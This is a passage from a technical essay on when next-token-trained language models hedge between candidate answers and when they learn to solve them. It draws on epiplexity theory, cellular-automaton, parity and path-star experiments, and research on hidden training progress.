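| How to find the right lemma among eight | 10 million | 3 | 30 million bits |
| One person's birthday | 10 | 8.5 | 85 bits |

The comma rule saves more than 800 times as many bits as the lemma skill, so we should expect a model to learn it first. But the model can only gain those bits once. After that, the lemma skill competes with facts like birthdays, and it saves as many bits as about 350,000 of them. A network with limited capacity would do better to learn the skill than those birthdays if the skill takes up less room than they do and doesn't need more computation than a forward pass allows.

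As a model learns the easy patterns, hard steps also become a larger share of the loss it can still remove. Suppose a model could remove 1 bit per token, of which hard reasoning steps account for 0.01 bits, or 1%. If training then reduces the rest from 0.99 to 0.09 bits, the hard steps account for 10%, although solving them would still save only 0.01 bits per token.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. Small networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each task stayed flat at first and then dropped, but the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly. They also measured the loss of the Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens of real text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. So even these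 older models had learned most of the easy patterns. The measurements don't show how much of the loss on the high-loss tokens is irreducible.

The theory also implies that a lot of loss remains in rare skills. The Pythia models' loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right, a model that learns ten times as many skills lowers its reducible loss by only about 17%.

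However, a model needs enough examples to learn a rare skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same theory and assumes that a model can learn a skill only if the corpus contains some minimum number of distinct tokens that use it. Rereading the corpus doesn't add to that number. Ten million lemma citations may be plenty for learning to check lemmas in general, but a method that works only in one narrow field might appear a few hundred times, which may be too few.

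### Does the pressure to solve ever stop?

Log loss always gives some push towards the right token. A network gives every token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In Wu and colleagues' version of the loss, the true token gets a reward of $1/p$, where $p$ is its probability. This implies that raising the token's score raises the log of its probability at a rate of $1-p$. At a probability of 1/8 the rate is 0.875, so every lemma the model hedges on produces a strong push. The push disappears only at a probability of 1, which softmax never quite reaches. Thrampoulidis shows that, for linear models, the loss stays above its floor as long as the weights are finite.

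But these pushes can cancel. Suppose a model can't distinguish the cases where Lemma 5 is right from those where one of the other seven is. Training pushes Lemma 5's score up by 7/8 in one eighth of the cases and down by 1/8 in the rest, so the average push is zero and the model keeps hedging. To do better, the network needs an internal signal at least weakly related to the right answer. Even then, the average push towards using a weak signal is small, and the model may stay on a learning plateau for a long time.

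A useful signal can come from skills that the model learned for other reasons. Michaud and colleagues found that, as models grew, the loss on most tokens improved at several different sizes. They suggest that several skills contribute to predicting such tokens. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes an account in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. It also cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. For example, a model might learn to recognise types of mathematical object because this helps it predict text throughout a textbook. It could then rule out four of the eight lemmas and reduce its loss by one bit, even if lemma citations alone were too rare to teach it that skill.

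## How does limited computing power decide between hedging and solving?

A predictor has to compute any internal signal about which lemma is right, and the amount of computation it can do is limited. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of prediction under such a limit. In this theory, an answer that the earlier text completely determines can still count as random if no predictor with the same limit can do better than hedge.

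The clearest case is a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try all $2^{256}$ seeds. After a few hundred bits, probably only one seed would still fit, and the predictor would make no more errors. Its total loss would be about 256 bits. In practice nobody can try that many seeds. If the generator is good enough for cryptography, no fast method predicts the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss, so a fast predictor loses about a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove this for every predictor that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

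### The shortest description of the data

The theory starts from a problem in data compression, which is how to send someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. You can send a program that gives probabilities to possible datasets, followed by the data encoded with those probabilities. This message is called a two-part code. Data with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so the length of the second part is the log loss. A longer program lengthens the first part but may shorten the second by more.

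Now add a time limit. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can compute these probabilities, and draw samples from them, within $T$ steps. If $|P|$ is the length of program $P$ in bits and $X$ is the dataset, the best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}.$$

The lengths of the two parts are then

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big].$$

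$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a predictor with this budget can learn from the data. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to that predictor. A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best available predictor is a tiny program that always assigns probability one half to each outcome. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none of either.

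In the lemma case, solving saved 30 million bits over 10 million citations, so a routine for checking lemmas belongs in the best program if it adds 5 million bits to the program's length. With only one million citations, the routine would save 3 million bits, less than its own length, and the best program would hedge. If the routine is too slow for the time limit, the best program hedges however many citations there are.

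The limit $T$ applies to the dataset as a whole. A language model is also limited at each token, because it gets only one forward pass there, however large the total budget is. Finzi and colleagues note that the definition can include other constraints, such as allowing only one kind of network.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so they estimated both quantities by training transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The final loss on new data gives the time-bounded entropy. The simpler of their two methods for estimating epiplexity measures the area between the loss curve during training and its final level. The area is small if the model learns everything at once, zero if it learns nothing, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. Their more careful method, requential coding, counts the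 bits needed to rebuild the trained model by training a second one on text that the first generates. It usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. *Requential Coding* (2026), which presents the second method in full, reports that larger models can be more compressible than small ones, so a bigger network doesn't necessarily contain more learned structure.

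### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 256 possible rules, and each rule fits in one byte.

Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row completely determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would have no loss. The results for three rules were very different:

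| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls almost at once | Low | Low | Solving |
| 30 | Never falls | As high as possible | None | Permanent hedging |
| 54 | Falls slowly throughout | Medium | High | Partial solving |

Rule 15 has a shortcut. Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the reversals cancel out after an even number of updates. If the row wraps round at the ends, the answer is the starting row shifted by 48 cells, and the model only has to learn where to copy from.

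Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. This is barely more complicated, but it has no known shortcut of the same kind. The deepest networks had nine layers to work out the effect of 48 successive updates. Their final loss was close to that of a predictor that gives each cell a probability of one half of being 1.

Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model can learn how these patterns move and predict much of the final row without simulating every update. This resembles ruling out four of the eight lemmas with a quick check.

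The flat loss on rule 30 fits the theory, but a flat loss alone doesn't prove that a network lacks computing power. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that transformers of width 128 did best on a different automaton task. At widths of 192 and 256, one training run at each width never got beyond predicting the average frequencies of the cell values, while other runs at the same width did. Those networks were large enough to learn the task, but training sometimes failed to find the solution.

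Finzi and colleagues also tested whether intermediate steps help a model predict the result of 64 updates of rule 54. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others predicted a series of rows leading up to it. Series of two, four or eight rows gave no advantage. A series of 16 rows, one for every four updates, did worse than direct prediction at small computing budgets but much better above a certain budget, where the total description length and the epiplexity both dropped abruptly.

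They suggest that the direct models had collected more and more facts about moving patterns, while the step-by-step models could use a short program that applied the rule repeatedly. They infer this from the code lengths and didn't examine the networks' internal workings. If they are right, room for intermediate steps let the models solve fully what they would otherwise have solved only in part. However, the step-by-step models were trained on data that included the intermediate rows.

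### Predicting backwards

The order of the data can also determine whether a predictor with limited computing power solves or hedges. In Shannon's information theory, which sets no limit on computing, order doesn't change the total uncertainty. The uncertainty about $X$, plus the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ once you know $X$, equals the same sum with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. This is called symmetry of information.

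Finzi and colleagues prove that it fails for polynomial-time predictors if one-way permutations exist. A permutation here is a function that maps each string of $n$ bits to a different string of $n$ bits. It is one-way if a fast program can compute it but no fast program can reverse it, except with negligible probability. Let $X$ be a random string and $Y = f(X)$. Write $L_{Y \to X}$ for the lowest total loss that a polynomial-time predictor can reach when it predicts $Y$ first and then $X$, and $L_{X \to Y}$ for the lowest total in the other order. Then for every constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough,

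$$L_{Y \to X} - L_{X \to Y} \;>\; c \log_2 n.$$

The proof uses a good predictor of $X$ from $Y$ to invert $f$. $X$ and $Y$ are both uniformly random, so each takes about $n$ bits to predict alone. Predicting $Y$ from $X$ has almost no loss, because a program can compute $f$. Suppose a fast model predicts $X$ from $Y$ and gives the correct string an average probability of $\phi$. Drawing one sample from the model would invert $f$ with probability $\phi$. Since $f$ is one-way, $\phi$ must be smaller than $1/n^c$ for large enough $n$. The loss is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct string. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is at least $\log_2(1/\phi)$, and therefore at least $c \log_2 n$ bits.

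This guarantees only a small part of the possible gap. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 2$, it is 20 bits, while a predictor that cannot reverse $f$ at all would lose all 1,024. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a sharper result for yes-or-no questions. $Y$ still contains all the information about $X$, but no fast predictor given $Y$ can do noticeably better than chance on a random parity of $X$ (whether a randomly chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones), so its best option is to give each answer a probability of about one half. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) describes a similar failure of symmetry for time-limited measures of the complexity of individual strings, also assuming that one-way functions exist.

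Finzi and colleagues looked for this effect in transformers trained on eight updates of rule 30. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but in the reverse direction their loss stayed above the minimum at every row length tested.

They say they chose rule 30 because researchers believe it to be one-way. But eight updates are easy to reverse when the whole row is visible. If you guess two neighbouring cells of the previous row, the rule determines the cell to their left, then the next, and so on round the ring. Each update allows only four guesses, so reversing all eight means checking at most $4^8$, or 65,536, sequences of guesses, however long the row is. An ordinary program could do this quickly. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the gap in this experiment, which must come from what these transformers could compute or learn. I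 think that makes the experiment more relevant to lemmas, since authors do manage to find them.

### Good hedging can be hard too

Hedging may also take a lot of computation, because the predictor has to work out which candidates are still possible and how likely each is.

In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid the first $h$ bits of a 32-cell starting row, with $h$ ranging from 0 to 5, and had the model predict the row after four updates. The hidden bits leave $2^h$ possible starting rows. No amount of computing can determine in advance which one is right, so the best possible loss is about $h$ bits, and the models reached it.

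In four updates, a cell can influence cells up to four places away, so five hidden bits leave up to 13 cells of the final row in doubt. A model that calculated the other 19 and gave each doubtful cell a probability of one half would lose 13 bits, compared with 5 for the best hedge. To lose only 5, the model has to use the cells of the answer that teacher forcing has already shown it. It could run all 32 candidate rows forwards, rule out those that disagree with the cells revealed so far, and predict the next cell from the rest. After a few cells only one candidate may be left, and the model can then predict the remaining cells with certainty.

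The computing needed for the loss to settle grew exponentially with $h$, which Finzi and colleagues consider consistent with this strategy. The evidence is indirect. They describe a single network size, three layers with a width of 256, for all values of $h$, so the amount of training grew but the computation in each forward pass did not. They also write in an appendix that the budgets were far below what enumerating all the hidden bits would need, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. The models learned to hedge almost perfectly, but we don't know how.

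The same thing can happen in a proof. Suppose the author writes "it follows that the sum is at most 4" and only then names the lemma. To predict the bound well while unsure of the lemma, a model would have to work out the bound that each of the eight lemmas gives. When it reads the 4, it can rule out the lemmas that give other bounds. A solver would do most of this work anyway.

#### A cheaper way to infer what is hidden

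In some problems, a predictor can infer hidden information without trying every candidate. Finzi and colleagues used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each chain had eight symbols and its own randomly chosen table of probabilities. The model saw the table with the probabilities for $h$ symbols missing, then had to predict a 512-symbol sequence.

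The model only had to look up the probabilities it could see. For symbols whose probabilities were missing, it could hedge by counting what had followed them so far, and this hedge improves as evidence accumulates. Suppose the probabilities after C are missing, and A has followed C in 6 cases out of 10. If all possible sets of probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for A is $(6+1)/(10+8)$, or about 39%.

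When only part of the table was missing, the models' final loss matched the theoretical value for combining both methods. They learned to look up probabilities first and to count later. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when the model saw the whole table or none of it.

The program that made the sequences drew symbols from the full table, so it had no need to count anything. The models therefore learned an inference method that the program didn't use. This is good evidence that learning to predict can teach a model more than how to imitate the source, at least where the inference takes little computation and each small improvement in it lowers the loss.

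### Chess games with the ending first

The chess experiment tested whether a model also learns more from a harder order. Finzi and colleagues took games from the website Lichess and wrote them in two orders, with the moves either before or after the final board. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the moves, but predicting the moves from the board requires inferring how the game might have reached that position. A predictor with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss in both orders.

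The models had 1 million to 160 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion tokens. Loss and epiplexity were both higher when the board came first. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

Finzi and colleagues then trained 10-million-parameter models on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, models trained on the two orders did about equally well. On judging which side was ahead, and by how much, the board-first model was clearly more accurate. They think it had to develop a better internal picture of the board to infer the moves. A simpler explanation may be that the board-first model had been trained to predict what comes after a board, and the other model hadn't. The evaluation task put the board first and asked for a judgement after it, while the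 puzzles consisted of move sequences. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Later work gives some support to the wider claim about transfer. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested". Two of them also co-wrote the original paper. They trained a separate model on each of five large text collections and compared its epiplexity with its average accuracy on seven tasks. The correlation was high, at 0.88, but was based on only five data points. When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a model of 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method.

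*PRECOCIAL* (2026), a study of programs that generate synthetic training data, found that epiplexity, a measure of how much a model has learned, distinguished broad types of program better than it ranked similar ones. In two of three searches for better programs, a program from an earlier round had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions of real text. What a model has learned may be of little use for the next task.

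### What this means for proofs and code

These experiments show that a trained network can end up doing no better than hedging on a short, fully determined problem, but they don't show which lemmas or bug fixes are like that. Rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short, and their descriptions give little hint of how differently training will go. Code probably includes problems across the whole range of difficulty. Predicting what a simple loop prints resembles running an automaton forwards, while inferring a faulty line from a wrong output is more like running it backwards.

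*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a commentary on the paper, applies the theory to mathematics. With unlimited computing power, a very short program could generate all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts by checking every possible string. With a time limit, the best program would probably be much longer, because it would have to store the patterns that recur most often in mathematics. On this view, much of what a model learns about proofs consists of shortcuts for searches that need more computing power than it has. That seems plausible to me, but the commentary offers it as an intuition and doesn't test it.

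The one-way theorem has little bearing on most published proofs. It concerns problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, whereas a mathematician did find the right lemma for a published proof, perhaps after several hours. A single forward pass may have too little computing power for the same search. Finzi and colleagues expect such smaller differences in computing power to matter too, including the difference between a fixed-depth network and one that can write a chain of thought, but they don't prove this.

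The lowest possible loss on real text is also unknown. In the automaton experiments, the researchers could calculate a perfect predictor's loss and attribute any loss above that to limited computing or incomplete training. Time-bounded entropy includes both the irreducible uncertainty and whatever the predictor couldn't work out.

A further problem for a limited model is that minimising log loss may not produce the best proofs. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model can match the true distribution, minimising log loss can select a model that generates poor text even though a nearly correct one is available. Suppose there are only two models to choose from. One always hedges evenly over eight lemmas. The other is certain and right 99% of the time, but gives the correct lemma a probability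 of $2^{-400}$ in the remaining 1%. The second model's average loss is about 4 bits and the hedger's is 3 bits, so minimising log loss selects the hedger, although it would write the right lemma only one time in eight.

A network that can lower its confidence avoids this extreme case. But even when no model gives such tiny probabilities, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the model with the lowest log loss can be further from the true distribution than the best available model, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Changing the loss at each token can't remove this growth. For a simple class of models, they also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no fast algorithm can keep the factor nearly constant as texts get longer.

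## Does training find the solution when hedging is easier?

Even when solving a step would lower the loss, training may never produce a model that solves it. The network must be able to represent the solution, and gradient descent must find it in a reasonable time. The transformers could have failed on rule 30 for either reason. Parity and path-finding are better tests of whether gradient descent can find a solution, because small networks can represent the solutions to both.

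### Parity with and without the working

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue random strings of $d$ bits with their parity (1 if the number of ones is odd, 0 if it is even). A share $p$ of the examples used a long form, which gives the running parity after each bit. The rest used a short form, which gives only the final parity. For the string 0111, the long form is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the short form is 1.

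The long form is easy to predict, because each step combines the last running parity with one more bit. The short form requires computing the parity of the whole string in a single forward pass. A shallow transformer can represent this computation by adding up the bits and checking whether the total is odd. But researchers believe that the number of examples standard networks need to learn it from answers alone grows exponentially with $d$.

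With 50 bits and $p = 0.25$, the models learned the long form but were still guessing in the short form after about ten million examples. We can work out what this costs. Such a model gives the correct long continuation a probability of $p$ and each of the two short answers a probability of $(1-p)/2$, so its average loss per example is

$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{2}{1-p} \;=\; H(p) + (1-p).$$

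The first term, $H(p)$, is the uncertainty about which form the example takes. It is irreducible and equals 0.81 bits at $p = 0.25$. The second term is one bit for every short example, or 0.75 bits on average, and computing the parity would eliminate it. The models did not do this, although the second term was nearly half of the remaining loss. They had already reduced the loss by about 12.5 bits per example by learning the long form, which has 50 tokens and appears in a quarter of the examples. That was about 94% of the possible reduction, and it did not require learning to compute parity in one pass.

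When the models sampled from their own probabilities, they wrote the long form with probability $p$ and got the answer right. Otherwise they guessed, and were right half the time. Their accuracy was therefore $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$, or 62.5% for $p = 0.25$. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, accuracy stayed near 50%.

To see why, consider the first token. In the long form it always equals the first bit of the string, and in the short form it equals that bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the likelier token, with probability $(1+p)/2$, and a greedy model writes it. The model must then either stop or continue. By Bayes' rule,

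$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{first token fits the long form}) = \frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

At $p = 0.25$ this probability is 0.4, so the model stops and gives the first bit as its answer, which is right half the time. The probability passes one half when $p$ passes 1/3. At $p = 1/3$, the long form and the two short answers are equally likely. In experiments with 25 bits, greedy accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect at about this value of $p$.

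With more training, some models learned to give the parity at once for strings of 11 or 12 bits, though at 12 bits only one run in three did so within 100,000 training steps of 256 examples each. This is good evidence that the limit at 50 bits comes from the difficulty of finding the solution during training, not from the size of the network.

### Rewarding correct answers

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained the same models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Greedy accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pretraining, while the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. The models had switched to writing out the steps, which they already knew how to do, rather than learning to compute parity in one pass.

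The arithmetic is simplest for STaR, an algorithm that keeps a model's correct outputs and trains on them with ordinary log loss. Long outputs are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so the share of long outputs among those it keeps is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Each round therefore doubles the odds of the long form. Starting from $p = 0.25$, one round raises the share to 0.4, above the threshold of 1/3. Crossing the threshold from $p = 0.01$ takes six rounds.

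Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model that predicts its first token from a weighted sum of the input bits, which can't represent parity. The proof therefore covers the case where a model can't produce the answer in one pass. The evidence that transformers can't do so in practice comes from the experiments.

The reward works only if the model has already learned the long form in pretraining. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, some models never reached high accuracy, even though their answers grew longer. When only 5% of examples included working, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining steps and succeeded more often after 50,000. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a graph task that its model can solve only by writing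 intermediate steps. With a reward for the final answer, the model learns to move through the graph one node at a time if the training problems include enough simple ones, but learning becomes infeasible without them.

Parity needs little depth of computation, so Tsilivis and colleagues also tested multiplication, which needs more. They trained GPT-2 models on 808,000 examples, a fraction $p$ with the full working of the grade-school method (the long form) and the rest without it (the short form). When the long form was rare, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, although in some runs accuracy under sampling jumped to about $p$. For five-digit numbers with $p = 0.25$, reinforcement learning then raised accuracy rapidly. For seven-digit numbers with $p = 0.1$, none of the three runs learned even the long form, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. The threshold for greedy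 decoding was close to 1/2 instead of 1/3, as one would expect, because the short form opened with a special marker and the first token therefore showed which form the model was producing.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, with the reasoning removed from 95% of the solutions. Over 30 passes through the data, accuracy rose but levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy to that model's level and then beyond it. As accuracy kept rising, the model's solutions stopped resembling the fine-tuning data, probably because it was drawing on its original pretraining. On the harder MATH dataset, models that had seen less reasoning also gained most from reinforcement learning, but those models had probably trained heavily on MATH before their release. The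 parity results are therefore much cleaner evidence for the mechanism than these benchmark results.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan described another failure in 2024, in a task where the model must plan before it writes its first step. In a path-star graph, $d$ separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model sees the graph's edges, listed in random order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one path. It must then write the path from the centre to the goal.

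Only the first step after the centre requires a choice. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct first step before it predicts the second. From there each node has only one outgoing edge, so the model can look up that edge and copy the next node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. A model that uses this cheat and guesses the first step has a loss of $\log_2 d$ bits on that one token (2.3 bits with five paths) and almost none on the rest of the path.

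The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly but found the right path in new graphs only about one time in $d$. To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the models a random first step. The models then almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Yet the task has an easy solution. Every node on a path has only one node before it, so the model can start at the goal and trace the path back to the centre. When the researchers reversed the target path, so that it ran from the goal to the centre, even networks trained from scratch learned the task.

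In the normal order, the model has to do all this tracing internally before it writes the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the loss on that one token is all-or-nothing. If the model traces four links correctly and one incorrectly, it ends up at an unrelated node and predicts no better than chance. If the network could perform any of ten operations at each of five stages and only one sequence worked, it would have 100,000 sequences to search, and getting part of the sequence right would not lower the loss.

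#### Was next-token prediction to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as a warning about next-token prediction in general, and conjectured that it would also occur in tasks such as writing stories. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this. He first confirmed that ordinary training fails on the original task even with nine-node graphs and a fresh supply of examples. He then tried small changes to the training, several of which made the task learnable.

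One change was to hide or replace some of the earlier correct nodes, so the model couldn't always rely on the cheat. Another was to train the model to rank the remaining nodes of the path in order. A third was to train it on branching trees and test it on path-stars. These changes reward the model for tracing more than one edge at a time.

Two further changes left the cheat available but created easier versions of the same problem. One replaced the goal with a random node on the correct path, and the other trained the model on paths of different lengths. If the node the model is given is next to the centre, the model only has to copy it. If the node is one step further out, the model has to trace one link back, and so on. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it offers no such subtasks, and that the cheat alone doesn't explain the failure.

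He also found that tracing was hard even when it required no choice. In one experiment, the model first had to list the first and last node of each path, and it succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in following a chain of links internally than in choosing between alternatives.

His methods worked on small graphs, with at most five paths and up to 15 nodes per path, and became less reliable as either number grew. Several of the methods keep the ordinary next-token objective, so his results refute the claim that next-token training can't learn the task. But they don't show that it can learn long searches.

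Later experiments support both sides. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training on graphs with two paths, however much data they used. When the model also had to predict the token after next, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples. In the smallest case, which they analysed, one node lies between the centre and the goal, so the token after next is the goal, which the model can copy from the question. Learning to do this trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the edge leading into it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results on every path-star shape tested when the model also has to predict its own next internal state.

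Huang and colleagues also tried binary trees, in which every node on the way to the goal branches. Ordinary training did begin to work on these trees, and it improved with more data and larger models. The cheat is useless on such a tree, and the last choices before the goal are easier versions of the first. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the model got 10% of new problems right with ordinary training and 87% when trained to predict seven tokens ahead.

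Ordinary text is probably easier to learn from than the original path-star task, because it contains easy and hard problems of the same type. But a lemma citation can have the same structure as the path-star task when the writer searches for the lemma without writing down the search.

### Steps in the training text

A model can fail to learn a task at all if its training data leaves out the intermediate calculations. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small transformers to find the route with the lowest total weight through a layered graph. Models trained on about 340,000 graphs with only the answers did not learn a rule that worked on new large graphs, but models trained on the same number of graphs with the intermediate calculations included did.

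Alberghi and colleagues compared an efficient method, which solves the graph layer by layer, with a method that follows one route to the end and then backtracks. The backtracking method produced working about 75% longer, so models given the same number of training tokens trained on about a third fewer graphs, but they solved more new ones. Padding the efficient working with repeated steps did not help. Next-token confidence was also higher with the backtracking method, which suggests that its steps were easier to predict.

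Training on written steps can also help a model learn to answer without them. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains models on full working and then gradually removes the steps. It proves that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way learns to compute the parity of a hidden set of bits in a single pass, which is computationally hard to learn from answers alone. This confirms that a network can have the capacity for a solution that direct training can't reach but another training method can.

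In some of their other experiments, a fixed mixture of longer and shorter working was enough, with no gradual removal. In the 2025 parity experiment, by contrast, the models saw both forms and never learned the short one. The size of the jump may explain the difference, since the short form required a jump of 50 bits. In a variant with 15 bits, the 2025 study added a third form that left out every other running parity, so the models had to jump only two bits at a time. Accuracy under sampling rose once when the models learned the full working and again later when they learned this shortened version.

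Mathematical writing also varies in detail. A textbook may check every condition of a lemma, a lecture note may check only the doubtful one, and a research paper may just cite the lemma. A model could plausibly learn the check from textbooks and use lecture notes to learn to compress it. But in the 2026 experiments, accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as the models did more of the work internally, and some models had learned shortcuts that suited only the training inputs.

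### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Training can make progress even while the loss is flat. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of $k$ bits out of $n$ and the network isn't told which $k$. The parity of any other set of bits, even one with a single wrong bit, is uncorrelated with the answer. A wide variety of networks still learned the task for up to 30 bits with up to four relevant ones. Their error typically stayed at chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

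Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that the gradient is slightly larger for the weights on the relevant bits, so those weights gradually grow while the predictions remain almost useless. This growth barely lowers the loss because, near chance, the loss falls only with the square of the model's advantage. Their experiments also count against the idea that training finds the right set by wandering at random, since some runs should then succeed early. They ran a million trials and saw no very early successes. The time to success depended mainly on the network's random starting parameters and much less on the order of the examples.

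Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small transformers to add up neighbouring numbers in a sequence, and found that their attention shifted gradually towards the right numbers well before the loss dropped. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) found that the accuracy of individual output bits rose long before the models got most whole answers right. So some progress may look hidden only because the measure of success is strict. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits a language model's loss by example and by direction of change in the parameters, revealing sudden improvements that the average hides.

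Hidden progress makes the search faster than blind guessing, but the number of training steps for sparse parity still grows roughly as $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$. With $n = 50$ bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of $k = 3$ bits and about 10 billion possible sets of $k = 10$.

Tasks that give partial credit are much easier, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an answer depends on two hidden random bits, A and B. Under XOR, the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Under NAND, it is 0 only if both are 1. The lowest possible loss depends on how many of the two bits the model can compute:

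| What the model can compute | XOR | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bit | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| One of them | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Learning to compute one bit doesn't reduce the loss under XOR until the model can compute the other, but under NAND it reduces the loss by 0.31 bits straight away, because the answer is certain whenever that bit is 0. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* shows this early reduction in a network trained on 32 tasks that each combine two parities. On one task, the loss dropped to about half a bit when the network learned the first parity and stayed there until it learned the second, when the loss fell to nearly zero.

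### Frequent skills first

Rarity also delays learning. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill could be proportional to $1/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the fraction of examples that use it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* adds the skill's difficulty, given what the network has already learned. If $\kappa$ measures that difficulty, the time to learn the skill is roughly

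$$T \;\propto\; \frac{\kappa}{p_k}.$$

Among 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones were generally learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When one task combines others, their frequencies also affect whether a network learns it by building on its components. Networks learned the component first when the combined task was only slightly more common, but mostly learned the combined task directly when it was five times as common.

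The $1/p_k$ rule is only one possible account. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, and argues that this model's predictions fit published scaling results somewhat better. The paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling either.

The order is fairly consistent in real language models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Models from different developers, trained on different data, reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and other more complex reasoning came late.

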